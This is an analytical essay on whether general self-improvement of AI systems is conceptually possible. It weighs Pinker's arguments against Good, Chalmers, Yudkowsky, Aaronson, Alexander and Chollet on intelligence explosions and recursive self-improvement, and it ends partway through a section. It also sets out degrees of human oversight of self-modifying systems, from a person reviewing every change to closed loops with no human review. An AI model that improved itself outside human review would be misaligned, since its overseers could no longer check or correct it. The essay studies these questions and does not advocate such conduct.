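# Whether general self-improvement of AI systems is conceptually possible

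## What general self-improvement means

An AI system improves itself when its own work makes it, or the system that replaces it, perform better. Researchers have written about self-improvement since the 1960s and have recently built partial versions, including programs that revise their own drafts, produce their own training examples, or write software that helps to build the next program. They disagree about how far such improvement can spread. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker holds that problems differ too much for any single ability to improve across all of them. In an essay published with a reply in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". AI companies' accounts sound quite different. Anthropic's model, Claude, was reportedly writing over 80% of the company's newly merged code by May 2026,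 according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

In September 2026, Pinker (2026) published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, turning down a public debate to which Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that OpenAI's GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than its earlier model GPT-3. Pinker replied in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Yet the two camps could agree on every fact above and still disagree, because a machine that writes most of a company's code may simply be an excellent coding gadget. Much of the disagreement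 depends on what "general", "self" and "possible" mean.

### What a system can improve

An AI model is usually a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by giving it examples, called training data, while a training program adjusts the weights step by step to improve the network's answers. This takes a great deal of computing power, often called "compute". After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

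A bare model only turns an input into an output. To make it do a job, developers put it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Many engineers call this a harness. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for a model that a scaffold runs in a loop. The model observes, acts (for example, by running code), looks at the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

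All of these parts can be changed. The scaffold is the easiest to change because it consists of ordinary text and code that a system can read and edit. Some changes do not last beyond the current job. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, but the model itself does not change. The gains level off after a few rounds (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). Edits to the scaffold's code and new entries in its store of skills stay in place for the next job.

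Changing the weights takes more work. A system can supply training data by writing examples or through self-play, in which it sets itself problems and tries to solve them. The network then trains on the results. The system can also rewrite the training code. Faster code doesn't directly teach a model anything, but it lets developers train for longer, or train a larger network, on the same budget. A system can also work on a successor's design by proposing a new network layout, choosing the data and running the experiments. The improvement then appears in the successor rather than in the system that did the work.

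How widely a gain applies probably depends on what was changed. A new tool for editing files helps with tasks that involve files. New weights can alter every ability at once, for better or worse, because the model uses them to produce every answer. Faster training code isn't specific to any task, so it helps with whatever the developers train next.

Whether a system has improved also depends on how its work is judged. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, meaning anything that turns a piece of work into a quality score, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a human rater, or a second model acting as referee. Across the 1,250 papers they collected, demonstrated gains increase with the strength of the evaluator, from weakest where a model grades itself to strongest where a formal checker can verify the result. Most of those papers are only months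 old, so the pattern is provisional, but it is a reason for caution. Fast gains on tasks whose results can be checked by a machine or settled by a clear standard do not establish gains on tasks that nobody knows how to score.

### Narrow, general, recursive, explosive

Self-improvement is narrow when a system's own work raises its performance on one kind of task. It is general when that work raises performance on many different kinds of task, including kinds that nobody was trying to improve. It is recursive when the improvement also raises the system's ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last.

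Two imaginary systems start with identical scores out of 100. Each spends a month only on getting better at writing fast training code.

| Task | Both systems, before | System A, after | System B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing fast training code | 40 | 85 | 56 |
| Reading X-rays | 55 | 55 | 64 |
| Translating contracts | 70 | 69 | 77 |
| Negotiating a price | 35 | 35 | 43 |
| Planning a warehouse | 50 | 51 | 55 |
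| Average | 50 | 59 | 59 |

System A has improved itself narrowly. It gained 45 points on the task it practised, and the single-point changes on the other tasks are noise. System B gained only 16 points on that task but also improved on the other four, which it never practised. This is called transfer, where a gain made on one kind of task carries over to another, and general self-improvement requires it. Both systems' averages rise from 50 to 59, so the averages don't distinguish them. To tell the systems apart, we need their scores on each task and we need to know which tasks they were trained for. With real systems, it is often hard to find out which tasks those were, because developers seldom publish everything they trained for.

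The scores don't show whether a system's improvement is recursive, because that depends on what happens in the following month. System A may well be the recursive one, since it is now far better at writing training code, which is part of how AI systems get better. If its successive rounds of improvement take twelve months, then six, then three, that is an explosion by the definition above, and it could continue while the X-ray score stays at 55. If every round instead takes twelve months, because the remaining gains get harder to find as quickly as the system gets better at finding them, the process is recursive but there is no explosion.

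Writers on the subject have used "explosion" more loosely, so a refutation of one author's version may not apply to another's. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, means a series of ever more intelligent machines, each designing the next, whether or not the pace quickens. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires both accelerating growth in some quantity and a resulting break in human history, and the quantity it examines is general intelligence. Generality is therefore part of the hypothesis that paper attacks, while the definitions used here make it a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

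### Whose work counts as the system's own

"Self" can refer to a single program that edits its own scaffold or weights and then runs in the edited form. It can also refer to a line of models together with the company that builds them. Here, the current model writes code and prepares data to help build the next model, while staff choose the goals and pay for the computers. Companies that report on models helping to build their successors are describing this second case.

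In November 2026 the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes it in a personal capacity, distinguished weak from strong recursion by who does the planning. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped smiths to make more iron and railways carried the rails for further railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. The author thinks this has never happened; even humans do not design better brains for their children. A study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, prompted the piece. The study found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The author suspects that human researchers, working towards goals set by human managers,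 very often specify these tasks.

The railway comparison makes the sceptical view look stronger than it is, because a train only carries rails to wherever an engineer wants them, while a coding agent makes many small decisions about what to write and what to try next. An AI system can play many roles between input and autonomous planner. Chen and colleagues distinguish some of these by who validates each change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal approves changes while people audit the outcomes. A closed loop runs without human review. Nearly all the work in their survey has a human on the loop, although they warn that outsiders see only what the big laboratories choose to publish.

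A broad rise in performance counts as general self-improvement only if the system's own work caused it and some of the gains came on tasks nobody was targeting. Suppose a company's models improve on all five tasks in the table over two years. The staff may have targeted X-rays one quarter and contracts the next, collecting special data each time. The broad improvement would then be the result of five narrow efforts, as Pinker's phrase about gadgets would lead one to expect. Or the company may have spent ten times as much on computing, in which case the model's own work may account for little of the gain.

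### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's definition

The classic argument that improvement could feed on itself comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. In an early sketch, Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. More money would buy one with that of a baby, and a little more would buy the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good gave the argument its lasting form three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In the wording that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, it runs as follows:

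1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

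Line 3 follows from the first two with a short argument from Chalmers. A machine that is better at design than any human can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans could make. If humans made the first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. Line 4 is less secure because it assumes that each machine does what it is capable of, and that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability. Chalmers calls the second assumption the proportionality thesis and describes how it could fail. If a 10% increase in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine is more intelligent than the one before, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

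Good defined his machine as one that already surpasses people at everything, and he described what would follow without explaining how a machine could become like that. Someone who believes that problems are too unlike one another for such a machine to exist will reject the argument at the definition. The self-improvement loop, however, needs only skill at designing machines. A system that beat every engineer at that but was mediocre at the rest could still start the loop, and the open question would be whether its descendants were good at anything else. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), Chalmers answers that the existence of a single general intelligence is a red herring, and that it is enough to have a capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other capacities people care about. The argument then depends on that correlation, which is a matter for measurement.

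Good wrote about machines that design other machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later defined recursive self-improvement in a way that also fits a single program. According to Zhang and colleagues, his 2001 and 2007 work on what he called "seed AI" defined it as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, as well as its performance on tasks. In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expanded this distinction into three levels. Mere self-modification changes a program's code without necessarily improving anything, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Weak recursive self-improvement improves a system's performance but not its method of improvement, so it runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement improves the method itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

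Yampolskiy's distinction between "weak" and "strong" depends on whether the improver has improved, while the newsletter's depends on whether people are still in charge. If a company's models, under close human direction, made each new generation of models better at AI research, the process would be strong by his definition and weak by the newsletter's.

### Three senses of "possible"

A thing is conceptually possible if someone can describe it without contradiction, so a married bachelor is not. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A ship that travels faster than light is conceptually possible, but on present physics nobody could build one. A thing is practically possible if people could bring it about with the money, data, computing power and time available to them. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the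 twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his estimate of what was practical by then but does not undermine his four-line argument.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, used the distinction against Pinker. He described an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster, if necessary by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nearly anyone would call it superintelligent. If thinking is a form of computation, such a machine is possible in principle, and whether people can achieve superintelligence is then "merely" an engineering question. Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including quantum physics and international politics, and that experiments would still yield data only as fast as the world allows. The point about experiments may be a strong objection to physical or practical possibility, but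 it doesn't show that the idea is contradictory. Aaronson's example doesn't settle the question of self-improvement either, because it describes a very capable machine but no step in which the machine makes itself more capable.

System B is conceptually possible. It works on its training code, and its scores also rise on tasks involving X-rays, contracts, negotiation and warehouses. Perhaps nothing like it will ever exist, but its description contains no contradiction, which is all that conceptual possibility requires. The heterogeneity objection holds that problems and environments are too unlike one another for any general ability to exist or improve. If tasks do have very little in common, gains will not transfer and real systems will look like System A. That would count against the physical or practical possibility of general self-improvement, but not against its conceptual possibility.

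To show that general self-improvement is conceptually impossible, an objector has to define it more ambitiously, for example as getting better at every possible task in every possible environment. Some of those tasks may conflict, so that doing better at one entails doing worse at another. Pinker has a similarly ambitious notion in mind when he calls the very concept of general intelligence "meaningless". The force of his objection depends on whether believers in general self-improvement are committed to a system that could solve all problems, or only to one whose scores on a set of tasks rise together.

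## Pinker's argument that there is no general intelligence to improve

Pinker doubted machine superintelligence in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), before language models could hold a conversation, and he refers readers to the book at the start of his November 2026 essay. The book describes intelligence as a set of software modules, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains, and rejects the idea that it is an elixir that can solve any problem. To address self-improvement, Pinker borrowed an example from the technologist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent program designs a faster processor for itself but must then wait while people build a factory, power it and bring in materials from around the world. The example is fair, but it covers only improvements that need new hardware. A program that rewrites its own training code needs computer time but no new factory.

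### The argument step by step

The steps are easiest to follow in the essay that Pinker published on Aaronson's blog in June 2022. They run as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. Whether a strategy is intelligent therefore depends on the goal and on the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is foolish for a team trying to lose, and one that suits professional rules may not suit college rules.
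3. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself. Someone or something has to build it into the system from outside, as natural selection did with human goals.
4. No physical system knows all the laws of the world it inhabits.
5. There are therefore "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments".
6. There will therefore be no all-powerful superintelligence, only a growing range of devices that each do their own job well.

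Self-improvement comes up only in the last step, where Pinker lists things he thinks will never exist, including "foom", slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement. He offers no separate argument against it, so if the argument in steps 1 to 5 fails, nothing else in the essay rules out a machine that improves itself.

Few people in AI would dispute the definition in step 1. New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) relays a remark that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, defined intelligence in almost the same words decades earlier. The post adds that such a definition makes intelligence a relation between a device and its environment. That seems right, but one device can stand in the same relation to many environments, just as a master key fits every lock in a building.

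The problem arises between steps 2 and 5, because step 2 is about strategies and step 5 is about the systems that come up with them, as a reader named Andrew Gauthier pointed out in the comments under the essay. Different rules may require different strategies without requiring different players. The same basketball player can learn both the professional and the college rules, and the same person can also drive a car, translate and look after a baby, with varying success.

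Step 4 is true, but it implies only that nothing is omniscient. General self-improvement doesn't require omniscience, because a system can get better at a hundred tasks while remaining ignorant of most of the universe. This distinction is easy to miss because Pinker's conclusion is about an "omnipotent" superintelligence.

Pinker also expected specialised machines for a practical reason. He saw little point in copying human intelligence when engineers could build the best possible driver, translator or predictor of protein shapes, and he doubted that anyone would care whether the best driver was also a good baby-sitter. Replying in the comments, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested that a system is usefully general if it can do above-average work in 80% of professions, starting with the ones that people can do remotely. People can check whether a system meets this standard without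 first agreeing on what intelligence is. Barak thought it a promising sign that the same models were already good at both writing code and completing text.

In a 2023 interview at Harvard, Pinker said that artificial general intelligence was as incoherent an idea as a "general machine". The comparison is odd, because an ordinary computer is a kind of general machine. Before Alan Turing described one in 1936, people expected to need a different machine for each kind of calculation. Pinker could fairly answer that a computer is general only in what people can program it to do, and that somebody still has to write each program. But that answer depends on who writes the programs, and AI systems now write many of them.

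### Three claims in one

By September 2026 Pinker had condensed the argument to a few lines of his open letter, which Alexander quotes in his reply. There he objects that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. He holds instead that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He seems to have held the same view in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, awards him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and deducts half a point for taking fifty pages to say so.

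Those lines contain three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them without the others. They also threaten different kinds of self-improvement:

| If this claim is true | Narrow | General | Recursive | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single quantity exists to raise | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Harder to define and measure |
| Goals and environments are too various for abilities to carry over | Unaffected | Defeated | Unaffected | Possible only within one kind of task |
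| Knowledge comes only from observation and experiment | Slower in some fields | Slower in some fields | Slower in some fields | Defeated wherever progress waits on the outside world |

Others besides Pinker object to treating intelligence as a quantity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that both men assume a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody has justified this assumption. Early intelligence testers were more careful. The psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that, for the purpose of discussing the tests, intelligence is simply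 what the tests test.

The objection is sound, but general self-improvement doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. System B, the imaginary system that practised only on training code, improved on all five of its tasks. It therefore ends the month better than it began, however those tasks are weighted, and we can tell this without measuring how much intelligence it gained. By contrast, a hospital that wanted System A only for X-rays would see no improvement.

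A scale matters more for an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, where rounds take twelve months, then six, then three, the pace quickens if each round brings a similar amount of improvement, but stays constant if each brings half as much as the one before. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring something with natural units, such as the hours of computing needed to train a model to a fixed score on a fixed test. They would then be reporting an explosion in that quantity, and readers would have to decide how much it matters.

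The claim about variety is a stronger objection. If goals and environments are so different that no ability carries over from one to another, general self-improvement will not happen. But narrow self-improvement would still be possible, and it could be recursive. Building AI systems is a goal that people pursue in an environment, so by Pinker's definition there is an intelligence for it, and a gadget could have that intelligence. A gadget that builds gadgets could build a better version of itself, and the better version could do the same.

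This gadget-builder raises another problem for Pinker. Suppose it produces a good X-ray reader when given X-rays and a good translator when given contracts. Each product is narrow, but any improvement to the builder improves all of them, including products that nobody had in mind at the time. Aaronson made a related point under the 2022 essay. He wrote that even if every AI sticks to one narrow goal, people would still face an unprecedented situation if such systems beat the top humans at any goal for which there was enough training data. Pinker might reply that staff still have to collect the data for each product, so they deserve much of the credit. How far that is true depends on how much special data each new product needs.

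The claim about observation and experiment is mostly about speed. Thinking can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, and a system that depends on such trials can't improve faster than their results come in. This makes an explosion unlikely in such fields. Improvement, even broad improvement, is still possible because a better system may learn more from the same data. The claim also has less force where researchers can run experiments on a computer, as they do for much of AI research.

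### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In Aaronson's example, the sped-up Einstein, given the physics of 1904, would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, all able to consult thousands of copies of themselves. He asked whether such a group wouldn't quickly become the leading intellectual force on earth.

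Pinker replied that a constant speed-up barely helps with an exponential search. Suppose a physicist can write any theory as a string of binary digits. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so a machine that tries them all needs 2ⁿ steps. Running it a thousand times faster lets it search strings about ten digits longer, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that could try every fifty-digit theory in a year could now try nearly every sixty-digit theory in that time, but two-hundred-digit theories would still be out of reach. Pinker said that scientists succeed because they search only the tiny region where true theories are likely to lie, which takes better intelligence, not just more speed.

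Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". His machine simulates Einstein, so it has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. If the real Einstein needed ten years to reach a theory, the simulation needs less than four days. Aaronson said he chose a copy of Einstein, rather than something smarter, because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible.

Aaronson is right about his own thought experiment. Pinker's arithmetic applies to a machine that tries every theory, which neither Einstein nor his copy would do. But Pinker's remark about quality matters more for self-improvement than either of them noticed, and it doesn't obviously help his argument. If one search can be better than another, a system could improve its own skill at searching, and the gain would be much larger than ten digits. If better judgement cut the number of options worth trying at each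 digit from 2 to about 1.4, the number of steps that used to cover every sixty-digit theory would reach theories of 120 digits. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether skill at searching for physical theories transfers to searching for new drugs or for flaws in a contract.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Aaronson overstated the importance of speed. He asked readers to imagine a mediocre scientist of 1910, who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin, running a thousand times faster. The result would probably be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced his 1905 papers in a day and general relativity in a week, but thought nobody could be confident how much more would follow. Aaronson had already allowed that a thousand years of Einstein might not yield much more than the historical Einstein did, though he called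 this a "radical, non-obvious position".

Davis's scientist shows what a system gains if it improves only its own speed. The gain is broad, because the system can do more on every task where time is short, but it doesn't help on tasks where the system lacks the right ideas. An AI system that made its own code run faster would be in the same position, unless it used the time it saved to train a better successor.

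Pinker's other reply was that science has to wait for experiments. Aaronson had partly anticipated this, since his Einstein has to wait a subjectively excruciating time for human physicists to report their results. It is harder to say how much remains to be discovered in data that people already have. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that special relativity rested only on Newton's mechanics and the classical theory of electromagnetism, which he dated to 1862. If he is right, the discovery was available for 43 years before Einstein made it. This is a single example from theoretical physics, but it suggests that experiments don't always limit how fast science advances.

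### The appeal to g

Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with the general factor, or g, a single statistical component that accounts for much of the variation in scores and also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. Pinker had himself defended g, and Sarah Constantin, a writer and friend of Aaronson's, asked him whether it was so unreasonable to think that g measures something that would still make sense some way beyond the highest human score. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes her question and Pinker's answer.

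Pinker called g "completely irrelevant" to AI. He said it measures differences within the narrow human range and has no theory behind it. He thinks it exists only because scores on tests such as vocabulary and memory for digits are correlated, probably as a result of the general fitness of the brain. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars and to an athlete's total in the pentathlon. A car with a powerful engine will often have a good sound system too, but the rating explains nothing about engines. He added that a statistician can always extract a single component from a set of correlated scores.

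That last point is true, but the size of the component varies a great deal. Suppose people take ten tests and every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. The largest component then accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variation. If r is 0, that is 10%, which is no more than any one test contributes. It rises to 37% if r is 0.3 and to 82% if r is 0.8. So the existence of a component proves little, but a very large one would be informative. Researchers have looked for such a component in animals and in AI models, and Alexander relies on their results.

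Even a large component doesn't explain why the scores go together. Pinker's comparisons with cars and athletes illustrate two possible reasons. A car with a powerful engine tends to have a good sound system because the manufacturer of an expensive car spends money on both, so tuning the engine won't improve the sound. Good swimmers tend to be good fencers at least partly because fitness helps in both sports, so an athlete who gets fitter may well improve at both. A self-improving system gets a general benefit only if its abilities are related the way swimming and fencing are.

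By Pinker's own account, g looks more like fitness than like the car rating. He links it to how fast neurons transmit signals and how much neural tissue there is. Anything that made the whole brain more efficient would presumably help with vocabulary, digits and much else, even if the brain were only a bundle of specialised mechanisms. In his June essay, Pinker had compared g to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but doesn't explain how cars move. Even so, doubling a car's horsepower will make it faster on most roads. General self-improvement therefore doesn't require a general intelligence, only that a system's specialised parts share something the system can improve, such as its hardware, its training code or the way it learns from data.

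Pinker's best evidence against applying g to machines is historical. If superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, he wrote, it would have existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old-fashioned programs could beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary, geometric puzzles and analogies. None of this helped anyone build a self-driving car or cure cancer. He also thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These examples do show that a machine can have one ability and entirely lack another that accompanies it in people. But programmers wrote a separate program for each test, so there was little reason to expect a gain in one to improve another. Modern language models use one set of weights for every task, so the programs of the 1970s are weak evidence about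 them.

In a later email exchange, *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania offered Pinker a more sympathetic suggestion. He wondered whether the long argument over g in humans had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that runs across species and machines. This may well be true, but it would explain only why people believe in such a scale. Whether machine abilities do rise together is a separate question.

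In his July reply, Pinker also clarified that by calling superintelligence incoherent, he meant that it isn't physically realisable. He accepted that people can define the word, just as they can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and that they could even recognise superintelligence if they saw it. Anyone can define Superman's powers, he argued, but this doesn't show that steroids, which make people stronger and faster, will eventually produce him.

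Aaronson saw that this changed the argument. He calls something "coherent" if people could recognise it when they saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, although physics presumably forbids it, but a square circle is not. Aaronson had thought Pinker was comparing superintelligence to a square circle, but Pinker now seemed to be comparing it to a perpetual motion machine. This comes close to settling the question of conceptual possibility, because people couldn't recognise something self-contradictory, so if they could recognise superintelligence, the idea contains no contradiction. The same reasoning applies to a machine that improves itself in many different ways, since anyone with a set of tests could recognise one.

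Perpetual motion would break the laws of thermodynamics, but Pinker didn't name a physical law that superintelligence would break. Aaronson pointed out that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy supply all limited the size of the human brain, and that evolution never selected anyone for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be a coincidence if the human brain had still come close to the best that physics allows. This is a good argument against a physical limit just above human ability, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems will raise themselves towards the limit or whether their abilities will rise together on the way.

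### Supersized machines

In a letter of September 2026, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report that relays The Decoder's account of the letter. He had made a similar admission in 2022, when he wrote that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. According to the report, he also takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He still thinks that AI systems are gadgets, though more capable ones than he had expected.

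Alexander answered with a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, argues that machines will never be larger than people. In Alexander's retelling, the idea of a "larger" machine wrongly treats size as a single quantity that runs from microbes through short and tall humans to elephants and beyond, when everything is big in some ways and small in others. A snake may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface but almost nothing inside, so it is naive to say that one thing is bigger than another. Alexander replies that a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Words like "bigger" are vague in close cases, such as a short fat man beside a tall thin one, but clear in extreme ones.

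The argument about quantity fails because things can be compared without a single measure. Size has several dimensions and no agreed way of combining them, yet a cruise ship is larger than a person on every dimension that people care about. Intelligence could work the same way. A machine that did better than every human on every test would be more intelligent than any human, and we could say so without a formula for intelligence.

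The parody is much less effective against the claim about variety, because the dimensions of size are connected in a way that abilities may not be. If an engineer doubles every length of a solid object, geometry guarantees that its surface becomes four times as large and its volume eight times as large. If the engineer instead stretches a snake to twice its length without thickening it, the snake gets no taller. System B resembles the enlarged object and System A resembles the stretched snake. No similar law guarantees that a machine that gets better at writing training code will also get better at reading contracts. The parody establishes that "better in every respect" makes sense, but someone would still have to show that a particular improvement makes a system better in every respect.

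The parody also answers an earlier version of Pinker's view. In June 2022 he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, and the cruise ship is a good reply to that. By the following month he had granted that people could recognise a superintelligence, and he denied only that they would ever meet one. A skeptic who holds this later view could accept the parody's point without changing his mind.

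Alexander has a better answer to such a skeptic. He accepts that current AI systems are better than people at many things and worse at others, but expects that, if they keep improving, they will eventually overtake people even at their weaker skills. He grants that progress will level off at some point, but sees no compelling reason to think this will happen just short of human ability. Past forecasts of where it would happen have a poor record. The argument works only if the weak abilities keep improving along with the strong ones. As evidence that they will, Alexander writes that translation, sonnet writing and political forecasting have improved together from one generation of models to the next, often without any specific attempt to train those skills.

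If he is right about that, the claim about variety is false in its strong form, because one process, training larger models on more data, has improved many different abilities. This still isn't general self-improvement, because people designed, funded and ran the process. But it suggests how general self-improvement could happen. If one process improves many abilities, a system that learned to improve that process would improve them too, without having to understand sonnets or politics.

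### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers's argument of 2010, which needs only a capacity that amplifies itself and others correlated with it, is a version of this idea. Call the first capacity G and one of the others H. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. G amplifies itself. When a system has more G, its ability to create systems with G rises at least in proportion.
2. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
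3. H is a capacity that people care about, and it loosely tracks G, in the sense that a large enough rise in G brings a rise in H.
4. Therefore, unless something interrupts the process, G will go on rising from one system to the next, and H will rise with it.

Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for G, and H could be skill at reading X-rays. Neither has to be a form of general intelligence, and each could have its own test. The objection that there is no single quantity of intelligence does not affect the argument, because the argument never adds G and H together.

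Chalmers's argument deals with the claim about variety less completely. Someone who agrees with Pinker can say that very few capacities correlate with G, in which case the explosion will be real but of little interest. They can also apply the claim to G itself, since AI research includes writing code, thinking of new methods, choosing which experiments to run and judging the results. A system might get far better at writing code but no better at choosing experiments. It would then run short of ideas worth carrying out, and G would stop amplifying itself. This seems a more promising line for Pinker than the one he took in 2022, because it doesn't depend on any view about what intelligence is.

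The word "loosely" also covers a wide range of cases. H might rise by a point for every point of G, or by a point for every hundred. It might rise at first and then stall, perhaps because the system has learned all it can from existing X-rays and needs data from new patients. If Pinker's claim about observation and experiment is right, capacities that need many new facts from the world, such as medicine, should stall sooner than those that need few, such as mathematics.

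The question is therefore which capacities are correlated with skill at AI research. A statistical correlation isn't enough, since Chalmers's argument requires a capacity that rises because G rises. When a company spends ten times as much on computing, its next model will probably be better at both AI research and reading X-rays. The two scores will go up together across the company's models even if neither affects the other, just as engines and sound systems both improve in more expensive cars. To observe a causal link directly, researchers would have to hold the budget and the data fixed, let a system work only on its skill at AI research, and then test its successor on tasks that nobody had trained it for. If Pinker is right, the scores for X-rays, contracts and negotiation should stay about the same, and if Alexander is right, most of them should go up.

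## Whether intelligence is tied to particular environments

Other critics of the intelligence explosion argue that intelligence depends on its surroundings. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network library Keras, made the fullest case in a 2017 essay. He argued that a brain solves problems only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, much as a faster conveyor belt doesn't make a whole factory more productive. He added that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and that existing self-improving systems, such as science, progress at a roughly steady pace.

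Yudkowsky responded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017), which quotes the essay passage by passage. He wanted to check whether Chollet's arguments rule out an intelligence explosion, not to prove that one will happen.

### The octopus and the Moon

Chollet asked readers to imagine a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use its limbs or live for more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations about hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He also cited children who had grown up in the wild and could no longer learn language when they returned to other people. He concluded that humans, like octopuses, are specialised in being the kind of animal they are.

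Yudkowsky replied that humans have walked on the Moon, which no octopus has done, although human evolution did not prepare them for it. Human reasoning still works there because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. An electron, for example, has the same charge on both. The part of the human brain that controls movement may well be too rigid to learn to control an octopus body, but people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

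The children who grew up in the wild show that a human brain needs other people in order to develop, but not how much it needs from them. Yudkowsky pointed out that human children have reliably grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. He also objected that Chollet's essay repeatedly moves from "some experience is required" to "so much is required that progress must be slow". If an AI system needed three days to learn to control an octopus body, its intelligence would depend on experience of that body, but the dependence would hardly matter.

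Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on this point, and Chollet later moved partly towards his view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet still maintained that all intelligence is specialised, but he allowed that every intelligent system has "some degree of generality". He described humans as specialised in the human experience, which is broad enough to include all five tasks used to test the imaginary Systems A and B. If generality comes in degrees, it makes sense to ask whether a system can increase its own generality.

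### Universal ability and general ability

Chollet also wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which are mathematical results about average performance over all possible problems. But general ability, which means doing well on the wide range of problems found in the actual world, is different from universal ability, which means doing well on every possible problem in every possible environment.

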